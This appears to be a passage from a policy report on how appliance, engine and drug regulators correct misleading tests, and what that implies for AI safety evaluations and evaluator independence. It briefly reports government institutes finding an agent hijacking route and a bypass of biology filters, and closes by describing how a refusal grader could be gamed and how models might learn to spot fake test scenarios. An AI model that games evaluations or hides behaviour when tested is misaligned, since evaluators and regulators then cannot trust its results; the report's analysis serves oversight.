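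Similar protection for AI labs would matter more in Europe, where fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, than in California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation. Relief from the European fine is a strong incentive to report a problem. California's fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, whose lawyers will worry more about lawsuits from victims.

Some American states let companies keep their environmental audits out of court, under statutes that critics called "dirty secrets" laws. A similar privilege for AI labs would be a mistake, because it could hide safety problems from the people they affect. ProPublica's account of the Big Kid booster seat relied on Evenflo's test videos and thousands of pages of its employees' sworn testimony. A law that kept voluntary safety tests secret could have kept those videos from the parents who bought the seat.

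American courts already use a narrower rule for repairs. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the change to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. A legislature could treat extra AI tests similarly. The decision to run one would not count as proof that the lab suspected a danger, but regulators and victims could still obtain the results. A lab that found a serious problem and released the model anyway would get no protection.

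## How do other regulators correct a test that misleads?

A flawed test stays in the rules until a regulator changes it, however much evidence a lab adds. Two American agencies have written procedures for correcting such tests. The Department of Energy (DOE) lets companies petition to test an appliance differently, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires engine makers to report when the agency's test gives unrepresentative results. Congress changed drug law after scientists developed alternatives to animal tests.

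### How an appliance maker gets a different test

Makers of many household appliances must measure energy use with the Department of Energy's test, both to prove that a product meets the minimum standard and to advertise its efficiency. The department's *Test Procedure Waivers* page explains that new designs sometimes make the test impossible to run or its result unrepresentative. The manufacturer can then ask for a waiver, which lets it use another test method. It must still test the product and meet the same standard in the same units.

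The current rule, eCFR's *Petitions for waiver and interim waiver*, accepts two grounds. Either a design feature prevents testing, or the test misjudges the product's true energy use so badly that it gives "materially inaccurate comparative data". The procedure then runs as follows:

1. *Petition.* Any interested person may file one. It must identify the models, the design feature that causes the problem, other manufacturers known to use similar designs, and any alternative method the petitioner knows of.
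2. *Publication and comment.* DOE publishes the petition without its confidential parts and invites comments. The petitioner must write to competing manufacturers, and may answer the comments within ten working days of the deadline.
3. *Interim waiver.* DOE can allow another method at once if the petition seems likely to succeed or if immediate relief would be good policy. It then has a year to decide the petition or change the test.
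4. *Decision.* DOE may attach conditions, including its own version of the alternative method. It can withdraw a waiver later if the petitioner's facts were wrong or the new method proves unrepresentative.
5. *Extension.* The petitioner can ask to add models with the same technology. Other manufacturers whose products have the same problem must file petitions of their own.
6. *Amendment.* As soon as practicable after granting a waiver, DOE must propose a change to the general test that makes the waiver unnecessary.

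Filing a petition does not excuse a company from the official test. But DOE's policy is not to take enforcement action over a model while a petition covering it is pending, so even a weak petition can delay enforcement.

### LG's air conditioners

In April 2018 LG petitioned DOE about three room air conditioners with variable-speed compressors. An ordinary compressor runs at full speed or not at all, whereas LG's slowed down in milder weather and used less electricity. DOE's test ran every unit at full load with an outdoor temperature of 95°F (35°C), so it did not measure the electricity saved by slowing down.

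LG proposed testing at four temperatures between 82°F and 95°F and averaging the results, with more weight on the more common temperatures. But any air conditioner works more efficiently on a cooler day, so comparing LG's average with a rival's result at 95°F would have been unfair to the rival. The method therefore used the average only to calculate an adjustment:

final rating = rating at 95°F × (LG's average / average of a comparable single-speed unit)

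Suppose LG's unit scores 12 at 95°F and averages 14.4 across the four temperatures. A single-speed unit that also scores 12 at 95°F might average 12.8. LG's final rating is 12 × (14.4 / 12.8) = 13.5, and the single-speed unit's rating stays at 12. Without the adjustment, LG could have advertised 14.4.

DOE granted an interim waiver after twelve weeks. Every comment DOE then received opposed the petition, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2019). The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, an efficiency group, agreed that the official test was wrong but wanted DOE to write a better one, in which the unit would respond to changing cooling needs. Friedrich, a rival manufacturer, questioned LG's choice of temperatures and its assumptions about single-speed units. Three California utilities complained that LG had submitted no data to justify its method, and pointed out that the three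 models already met the minimum standard, so the official test was not keeping them off the market.

DOE ran some tests of its own. It agreed that the efficiency group's idea might be more realistic, but found that existing laboratories were not built for it and that the results might not be repeatable. It also found that LG's assumptions about single-speed units largely matched its own data. In May 2019 it granted the waiver with some modifications, and added a fourth model that LG had requested in March.

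Two other manufacturers, Midea and GE Appliances, then got waivers for similar products. The Department of Energy (DOE) rule *Energy Conservation Program* (2021) added a method for variable-speed units to the general test, and manufacturers had to use it from 27 September 2021. The whole correction took almost three and a half years from LG's petition, but LG could use a better method after twelve weeks. DOE settled for a method that it could defend and laboratories could run, although a more realistic one was conceivable.

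### PB Heat's boilers

PB Heat, a boiler maker, had a complaint that sounded similar. Its oil-fired boilers could save fuel by recovering heat from water vapour in the exhaust, but only if the water returning from the radiators was cool enough. DOE's test used return water at 120°F (49°C), which was too warm for this. In March 2006 the company asked to publish a second efficiency figure, measured at 90°F (32°C), next to the official one.

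DOE refused PB Heat a waiver in April 2010. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2010) explained that the boilers could and did run at the official temperature, and that PB Heat had supplied no data on how often they ran at lower ones. Rival manufacturers had also pointed out that cooler water would improve their own boilers' results. One of them, ECR International, expected a gain of one to three percentage points. A waiver for PB Heat alone would have made its boilers look better than similar ones from other companies.

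DOE agreed that PB Heat had raised a legitimate question about the test, but said it should settle the question for the whole industry by changing the general rule. Meanwhile, PB Heat could publish the extra figure in its sales literature, as long as it also gave the official one and did not mislead customers. It could not put the extra figure on the official energy label. PB Heat had waited four years for this decision, which refused its request but explained that it could do most of what it had asked.

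The two decisions show what "comparative" means in the rule. DOE's old test put variable-speed air conditioners at a disadvantage against single-speed ones. Its boiler test underrated a whole class of similar boilers, so a shopper comparing two of them could still pick the more efficient one.

An AI regulator should not copy the word "comparative" from DOE's waiver standard. A cyber test that cuts every run short may still rank the models correctly, so nobody would have grounds for a waiver under that standard. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what the model can do, even if rival models can do less.

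### When silence meant yes

DOE was often slow to grant interim waivers. Of 33 it examined from 2016 to 2018, it granted only four within 45 business days. The average wait was 162 days for requests from 2016 and 208 for those from 2018. Manufacturers that could not certify a product without a waiver had to keep it off the market.

In December 2020 DOE gave itself a deadline. Under the Department of Energy's *Test Procedure Interim Waiver Process* (2020), if it had not answered within 45 business days, the company automatically got its interim waiver and could use the method it had proposed. DOE wanted the cost of its delays to fall on itself and no longer on the applicants. If it later rejected the method, the company had another 180 days to stop using it. DOE was supposed to decide within a year of an interim waiver, so a company could have used a bad method for up to

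365 + 180 = 545 days

or about 18 months, and longer if DOE missed that deadline too.

The Biden administration ordered a review in January 2021, and by December the Department of Energy (DOE) had abolished automatic approval of waivers. The main example in DOE's August 2021 proposal was a petition that GE Appliances had filed that April for some refrigeration products. The first version left out necessary information about how people used the products. DOE sent questions and GE revised the petition twice, but DOE needed another round of answers before it understood that GE's method left out some of the energy use. DOE refused the waiver after 55 business days.

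The other, older example is from 2016, when AHT, which makes commercial refrigeration equipment, asked DOE to let it rate multi-mode cabinets as ice-cream freezers only. DOE took 102 business days to determine that this would misrepresent the other modes, and it granted only part of the request.

Neither company got a waiver by default. AHT's petition came before the 2020 rule, and GE's revisions had given DOE extra time. The examples therefore show how the rule could have gone wrong, and DOE had no count of bad methods that had been allowed by default. Bradford White, a manufacturer, asked for data showing that bad tests would waste more energy than delaying efficient new products would. DOE explained the risk again but gave no estimate.

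The argument against automatic approval is still strong. Confusing petitions need the longest review, so approving any petition that DOE hasn't answered by the deadline rewards companies for being hard to understand. DOE could always have refused petitions in time, but it would then have refused some good ones merely because it had not finished reading them.

Environmental groups called the rule a loophole, and even the manufacturers Carrier and Lennox supported the change. The industry's trade association, AHRI, warned that a company could gain an unfair advantage from a fraudulent waiver. Some companies wanted to keep automatic approval for products with the same technology as one that already had a waiver. The Department of Energy's final *Test Procedure Interim Waiver Process* (2021) rejected this too, because two products that share a technology can still differ in ways that affect the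 test.

DOE now promises only its "best efforts" to answer within 90 business days. That closed the loophole, but DOE no longer faces any consequence for answering late. A regulator could instead let a missed deadline trigger something other than approval, such as a public explanation or a decision by a more senior official.

### The duty to report a misleading engine test

A company is unlikely to petition DOE about a test that makes its product look better than it is. The rule would let a rival or a campaign group file instead, but they know less about the product. EPA addresses this problem in its testing rules for truck, ship, locomotive and other engines. Under eCFR's *Applicability and General Provisions*, a manufacturer "must notify" the agency if good engineering judgment indicates that the official procedure gives unrepresentative emissions results for its engines.

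This duty applies whether the test is too easy or too hard. A manufacturer that knows, as Volkswagen did, that its engines pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory can't defend itself by saying it ran the official procedure correctly. EPA then works with the manufacturer to decide whether and how to change the test, and generally makes any change for all manufacturers. It considers whether other rules already cover the kind of driving in question, whether the flaw affects the company's ability to show compliance, and whether the pollution controls needed to pass the test would work about as well on the road.

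The duty has two exceptions. A manufacturer doesn't have to report an unrealistic feature of the test if the measured emissions still match those in real use. This is sensible because every laboratory test is unrealistic in some way. The manufacturer also doesn't have to look for new information about how people use its engines, or to collect measurements from the road.

The second exception is a serious weakness because it protects manufacturers that don't look for problems. Measuring emissions on a real road may create a duty to report, which a manufacturer can avoid by testing only in the laboratory. EPA presumably did not want to require every small manufacturer to run a research programme. Frontier developers have much larger research budgets, so their duty could include a modest search, such as checking each required test against what their own staff have seen the model do.

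An engine maker needs a certificate from EPA before it can sell an engine. EPA can also cancel a company's certificates if the company intentionally gave it incomplete information, including by ignoring repeat tests that showed higher emissions. An AI developer that ran a test five times and reported only the safest-looking result would be doing much the same thing.

### Proving that another method is as good

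An engine maker that wants to use different equipment or a different technique must show EPA that the results will be at least as accurate and repeatable as those from the required method. Anyone can apply, including a company that makes measuring instruments. The agency may approve a simple case on a written explanation alone. For a harder case, it can ask for the theory behind the method, instructions for using it, and measurements from both methods.

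The applicant calibrates each method separately against a known standard, such as a gas of certified concentration. It then repeats the measurements at least seven times with each method and runs two statistical tests. The t-test checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain:

t = |average 1 − average 2| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary, and n is the number of measurements. The F-test checks whether the new method is much less consistent than the old one by dividing the new method's variance (s²) by the old method's. The applicant passes if t and F are both below the limits in EPA's published tables.

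J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces a worked example from the regulation. The official method averages 1205.3 over 11 measurements, with a standard deviation of 9.399. The alternative averages 1123.8 over seven, with a standard deviation of 10.583. This gives

t = 81.5 / √(9.399²/11 + 10.583²/7) ≈ 16.6

The limit for laboratory tests is about 1.8, so the new method fails badly. It would pass the F-test, because F is (10.583 / 9.399)² ≈ 1.3 and the limit is about 2.5. Its readings are almost as consistent as the official method's but nearly 7% lower, so an engine maker could have used it to make a dirty engine look cleaner.

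The t-test has a flaw of its own, since failing to find a difference isn't proof that two methods agree. If both methods have the same standard deviation s and the applicant measures seven times with each, it passes as long as the averages differ by less than about

1.78 × s × √(2/7) ≈ 0.95s

A gap of 9 will pass if the standard deviation is 10, and a gap of 47 will pass if it is 50. The F-test doesn't help when both methods are equally noisy, and AI tests are often noisy.

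American drug regulators generally require a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine to show that the copy's absorption into the blood is between 80% and 125% of the original's, with the whole 90% confidence interval inside that range. Noisy data widen the interval, so a careless study is more likely to fail. An AI regulator that had to approve a substitute test would do better to copy this approach and set the largest acceptable difference in advance.

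Even then, the lab would have shown only that its test agrees with the required one. If the required test stops a model too early, a better test should give a higher score, so requiring equivalence would rule it out. EPA mostly avoids this problem by allowing methods that are more accurate than its own and by treating unrepresentative procedures as a separate issue. It can also approve a method that fails the statistical tests because it reads slightly high, since a company can't use such a method to hide pollution. An AI regulator could likewise be quick to accept substitutes that make models look more dangerous, and reserve its scrutiny for those that make models look safer.

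### Animal tests for new drugs

For decades, American law mentioned animal tests among the evidence a company needed before it could try a drug on people, and drug companies and officials generally read this as a requirement. But animal tests can make a dangerous drug look safe. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, their immune systems attacked their own bodies and several organs were failing, though all six survived.

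In December 2022 Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which replaced the reference to animal tests with a broader one to "nonclinical tests". These can include tests on human cells, computer models, and "organ chips", small devices in which living human cells imitate part of an organ. Companies may still use animals, but the law no longer favours that method. This moved it from nearly prescribing a test toward setting a quality standard.

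By then, there was some evidence for the alternatives. Earlier that month, Lorna Ewart and colleagues had published a study that tested a liver chip on 27 drugs with known effects on people's livers. The chip flagged 87% of the harmful drugs and none of the harmless ones. Ewart worked for Emulate, which makes the chip, so the result needs independent confirmation. But the study was well designed because it compared the chip's results with what had happened to patients, not just with animal test results.

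Practice changed more slowly than the law, and in 2026 animal tests were still routine for most new drugs. A company that has spent years on a drug will choose whatever evidence it expects officials to accept, and those officials knew animal studies best. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. In December it proposed letting developers of some antibodies shorten or skip six-month studies in monkeys. The FDA's regulations still mentioned animal tests, and that month the Senate passed a bill that would make the agency rewrite those regulations.

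A legislature that removes a bad test from the statute therefore has to give the regulator enough expertise to judge the alternatives. Otherwise companies will keep running the old test because it is the safe choice.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Some of these rules would work for AI almost unchanged. A regulator could require a developer that complains about a test to propose a replacement, and could set an expiry date on any temporary permission. DOE's duty to amend the general test is especially valuable because it stops a correction from benefiting only the company that asked for it. The EU's Code recognises that providers may find better methods, but it contains nothing as definite. A duty to report like EPA's would cover the flaws that labs have the least reason to mention.

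The statistics are harder to transfer to AI, because an engine's emissions have a true value to measure. An engineer can calibrate an instrument with a gas of known concentration, then put it in a truck and check the laboratory result on the road. AI testers have no model with a known level of danger to calibrate against, and models with planted abilities are only a rough substitute.

Emissions over a fixed driving cycle are also an average, which engineers can estimate precisely by repeating the measurement. A dangerous ability is closer to a maximum, the most that anyone could get the model to do. A test can show that the maximum is at least a certain level, but repeating it can't rule out that a cleverer attacker could get more. The results of two AI tests might therefore agree perfectly and still be far too low.

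Rival labs may also be less useful as critics. Friedrich objected to LG's method because LG's better rating could have cost Friedrich sales. If a lab asks for an easier safety test that every developer would get, its competitors have little reason to object. An AI regulator would have to rely more on independent evaluators and campaign groups, and some of them would need access to details that the regulator couldn't publish, such as the questions in a weapons test.

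Finally, appliances and engines change slowly enough for a formal procedure to keep up. LG's compressors had changed little when DOE finished amending its test three and a half years later. But a waiver for a cyber test based on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities would have been out of date one model later, when GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the range where Sol had failed. DOE refused to assume that two air conditioners with the same kind of compressor would need the same test, and an AI regulator has much stronger reason to make a developer justify its alternative method again for each new model.

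## What channels connect labs, evaluators and regulators, and what do they lack?

American makers of appliances and engines know where to send a complaint about a test and roughly what will happen to it. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI safety test can take it to several bodies, but none of them was set up mainly to receive such complaints. The successes and failures of the older procedures suggest that a good channel needs five things: a duty to report known flaws, a deadline for an answer, a public record, a rule for what to do until the answer comes, and funding that doesn't depend on the labs.

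### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has had the strongest powers of any of these bodies since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91), the office can test a model itself (Article 92), and the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk or take its model off the market (Article 93). An official who suspects that a lab's test was too weak can ask how the lab ran the test, run a better one and act on the result.

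These powers help officials get information from labs more than they help labs volunteer it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office "may initiate a structured dialogue" about a company's internal testing before it asks for access to a model. That dialogue would be a good time for a lab to explain that a test is misleading, but the office decides whether to hold it.

The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations lets a company object to an outside expert, but the company cannot formally object to the expert's test until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. By then, the two sides are already arguing about a possible fine. The company can write to the AI Office earlier, but the office has no duty to answer.

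People outside the labs can use three channels that opened in August, which Mätzler lists as a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for "downstream" providers (companies that build products on someone else's model). If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the case. The regulation doesn't give evaluators or employees this right. All three channels are for reporting companies that may have broken the rules, and a lab that faithfully ran a bad test may not have broken any.

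Outsiders could comment on the evaluation rules. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) sent the Commission seven recommendations on the draft and supported its broad powers of access, which the final regulation kept. But the consultation was about procedure and ended before the office had tested anything under the new rules. The office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

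### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act also created a panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel's tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models, including benchmarks, so it is probably the best place in Europe to send a technical criticism of a test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. If three members ask, the chair may have a hearing organised to gather evidence from outsiders, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. If a third of the panel's members agree, it can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel publishes its opinions, apart from confidential material.

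The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk in Europe. It needs the support of a majority of members, or 31 people on a full panel. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, though it can pause that period by asking for more information. Because an alert has to concern a model, the panel could issue one if a bad test had let a dangerous model through, but it couldn't use one to report that a test was bad in general.

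Panel members may start work on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who chose to spend a month showing that a popular cyber test is worthless would not be paid. This discourages experts from investigating flaws the office doesn't know about, since it is less likely to request studies of them.

The panel is also very new. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

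### The taskforce and the next version of the Code

Most developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have a more direct route to the AI Office, because they belong to the Signatory Taskforce it chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* explains that members can comment on draft guidance and discuss new research that bears on the Code. The office must convene the group at least once a year and has promised to register the meetings publicly.

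In practice the taskforce meets more often. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on the real-world use of models could complement tests done before release. Such data could show when a test was falsely reassuring, because a model that looked harmless in a test may behave differently with millions of users.

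The taskforce's weakness is that labs are guaranteed seats, while evaluators and campaign groups contribute only if it asks for their views. The office will therefore probably hear mostly about tests that are too strict.

Guidance can clarify the Code, but only a revision can change its commitments. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, after which signatories can sign the updated text. The Code dates from July 2025, so the first review should come by about mid-2027. A developer that releases a model every three months could release eight models between reviews, all under the same wording. Labs can replace their own tests in the meantime, but they can't fix a flaw in the Code's own rules, such as the exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe" models.

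### California's annual review

SB 53's review process is faster but narrower. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on keeping the definition of "frontier" current. That's reasonable, since a threshold based on computing power will become outdated. But the department reviews only which companies the law covers, and nobody is required to review whether those companies' tests work.

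An employee can raise a bad test under the law's whistleblower rules. A large developer must give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation inside the company, and must send monthly updates to whoever made the report. No other channel described here guarantees critics a regular response, though the response comes from the company. The law also protects these employees if they go to the state's attorney general. An engineer who only thinks that a test is poorly designed may not qualify, because the danger has to be specific and substantial.

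Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Misleading tests rarely fit that description, because the results and the documents reporting them usually look ordinary.

Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and they recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also consider it an important early choice how much detail the state expects in safety frameworks. If the purpose is to gather evidence, the state could easily ask each developer which tests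 it no longer trusts and why. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of this in their system cards.

### Agreements with government institutes

Researchers at government institutes talk to labs more often than most regulators do, usually about technical details. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AISI has similar arrangements, and in December 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Google DeepMind on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning.

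These arrangements have produced improvements. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its customer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that AISI had found a general way around the filters that block dangerous biology questions, and that it had redesigned the filters in response.

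In both cases the institutes' feedback changed a product. Outside government, feedback has also changed a test. Academic researchers built the SWE-bench benchmark from real software bugs, and OpenAI used it in its safety framework as one measure of whether models could act autonomously. OpenAI noticed that some tasks were impossible or graded unfairly. In 2024 it paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 tasks, and found that descriptions were often too vague and that many automatic checks might reject correct solutions. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then published a version with 500 sound tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original and 33% on the new version.

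The old test gave false reassurance by making models look less capable than they were, and OpenAI deserves credit for correcting it. But the correction also helped OpenAI commercially, because a higher score on a programming test attracts customers. Nobody should expect labs to put the same effort into correcting a biology test that underrates how much their models could help someone make a weapon. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the corrected programming test after finding more faulty checks and signs that models had seen the answers in training.

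Labs' cooperation with the institutes also depends on goodwill. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but the decisions were its own, and AISI could not insist on testing the model.

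### The international best-practice document

The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU that includes Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Its *Best Practice* document of July 2026 advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

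Much of its advice would prevent familiar flaws. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, read the questions where they can, check for saturation, and compare the automatic grader with human judgement on a sample of answers. If they adjust prompts to improve a model's performance, they should record every change and its effect.

The network also says that fair testing means always scoring answers in the same way, but doesn't always require giving every model the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do, so evaluators who want to measure the most each model can achieve should tailor the prompts. This is a sensible answer to labs that object to a standard test because it favors a rival's model.

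But the document leaves out most of the hard cases. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents in any depth, and it excludes tests of safeguards, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, where an accurate score can still lead to a wrong conclusion. It also calls the use of lighter versions of tests an open research question. The EU's Code already lets a developer skip outside testing based partly on "light-weight" benchmarks, so it relies on a practice that the EU's own expert network has not yet endorsed.

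### What is missing

The table compares the channels on the five features.

| Channel | Duty to report a known flaw | Deadline for an answer | Public record | Interim rule | Funding independent of labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Only in reply to a request | None for critics | Little so far | Can restrict a model, but has no procedure for replacing a test | Yes |
| Scientific Panel | No | Two weeks, for alerts about models | Opinions and hearings | No | Yes |
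| Signatory Taskforce | No | No | Register of meetings | No | Public chair, lab members |
| Revision of the Code | No | Review at least every two years | Published text | No | Yes |
| California's review | No | Yearly, on definitions only | Report to the legislature | No | Yes |
| CAISI and AISI agreements | No | No | Whatever the parties publish | No | Yes, but labs control access |
| International document | No | No | Published advice | No | Yes |

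No channel obliges a lab to volunteer that a required test is too easy. The Code's duties on validity come closest, since a signatory that knows its test is bad can't honestly rely on it. But the signatory can switch to another test without telling anyone, and a rival that uses the same bad test may never learn what was wrong with it.

The lack of an interim rule may matter more. A lab that reports a flaw still has to decide whether the old result counts in the meantime, and without a rule it can choose whichever answer lets it launch. A regulator could settle this in advance by treating any disputed pass as inconclusive, so that the lab must add safeguards or better evidence before relying on it. A disputed fail would stand until somebody independent had rerun the test. The rule favors caution because wrongly delaying a safe model usually does less harm than wrongly releasing a dangerous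 one. It would need a deadline for resolving disputes, or a rival could block a launch just by disputing a test.

### Who can be trusted as an evaluator?

All these channels need someone to decide whether a complaint is right, and in 2026 politicians, labs and evaluators argued about who that should be. *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (Khari Johnson of CalMatters, in Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) describes the main problem, which is that private evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California assembly, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

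In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. The same month, California Governor Newsom signed two laws. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. OpenAI welcomed the laws as a step in the right direction but said it would prefer federally required assessments.

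Evidence from another industry suggests that how evaluators are paid matters a great deal. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one type of smoke particle, while independent checks found that 59% did.

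For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. It also had other engineers repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Still, this is much better evidence than anyone has about AI evaluators, and a regulator could adopt all the changes together.

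The EU has copied parts of it. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to test a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It can choose the expert from a standing list, and the company being tested can object but has no other say. But these rules apply only to tests that the Commission orders. The developer still chooses the evaluators for routine outside tests under the Code. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence those evaluators need, and published the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

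A strict ban on past ties would leave few candidates because the field is small. For example, since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. It is more practical to disclose such ties, as the Carnegie report does, and to have a second team repeat important tests.

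Evaluators could also work inside the labs. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require this, and Hungary has proposed it for the EU. Embedded evaluators would see far more than a visitor with ten days of access, but they might come to adopt the labs' views. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to station its examiners inside large banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis a review led by David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, found that its supervisors had been too deferential. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce this risk, but labs would worry more about trade secrets.

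### Proposals for new institutions

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have the US government license independent evaluators, whereas Anthropic's leaked bill proposed only registering them. Licensing gives a regulator some leverage, because it can revoke the licence of an evaluator who keeps using a test known to be broken. It also lets evaluators report a flaw to someone other than the lab that pays them.

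Evaluators can't be licensed without a standard to judge them against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework because its main requirements rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". It said the proposal had compressed several years of work into single sentences. The same criticism applies to any licensing scheme that starts too early. If officials had to approve tests next month, they would probably approve those already in use, including the bad ones. A licensed evaluator might then hesitate to depart from them.

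Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, wants the federal government to have its own role in testing. A bill she introduced in 2024 would have established CAISI's predecessor in law and set up testing facilities with the national laboratories. The full Senate never voted on it. Government testers don't need a lab's fees, and the national laboratories can handle classified weapons data that a private firm can't. But testing under the bill would have been voluntary, so a lab could have refused to submit its model. Government testers also answer to politicians, who may want a domestic company to do well.

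Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and pay fees.

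A body like this could correct a test faster than a legislature. FINRA's rule changes also follow a procedure that AI testing lacks. FINRA files a proposal, the SEC publishes it for comment, and the SEC must then decide by a deadline, which it can extend to at most 240 days. If it misses the deadline, the change legally counts as approved. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a change that made a safety test easier, for the same reason it was a bad idea for appliance tests.

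With a compulsory fee, the industry would be paying for its own regulator. This is better than a contract, because a lab can drop an evaluator it dislikes but can't stop paying the fee, though it doesn't remove the industry's influence. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police dealers on the Nasdaq exchange. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers, and the association agreed to give outsiders a majority on its board.

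Christie and Schultz, both outsiders, found the problem because the prices were public. If AI labs get a self-regulator, its test results and the complaints about its tests should also be public, as far as safety allows, so that outsiders can find problems there too.

Martino Lena's proposal is more modest. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where labs must make judgements that science alone can't settle, and to require each lab to explain its decision at each one. One of her examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which refused to help in some tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but another lab could count refusals as failures and publish a much lower score for an identical model.

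Officials could use her list to see such differences and ask about them, but not to determine which choice was right, which she deliberately leaves to the labs. Companies might respond with boilerplate, as they often do with disclosure rules. Still, the list would take little work, since a first version could draw on published system cards. It would help most with flaws that come from hidden choices rather than mistakes.

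### When publishing a flaw would help someone cheat

A public record of a flaw has a drawback if it also shows how to pass the test. Suppose a program grades whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and counts any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. A developer that reads about this could train its model to apologise first and then answer. An article listing the signs that a scenario is fake could also end up in the next model's training data and help it recognise fake scenarios.

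Many flaws can be published without helping anyone cheat, such as a saturated benchmark, an incorrect average or a sample that is too small. The regulator should publish a reported flaw unless the person reporting it explains how publication would help someone cheat.

Software companies have a workable model for disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds a security hole usually tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time to fix the problem before going public. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. An AI regulator could handle a flawed test similarly. It would tell independent evaluators the details at once, but tell the public only that the test was under review and whether its scores were likely too high or too low. Labs would then know how far to trust the result without learning how to exploit the flaw.

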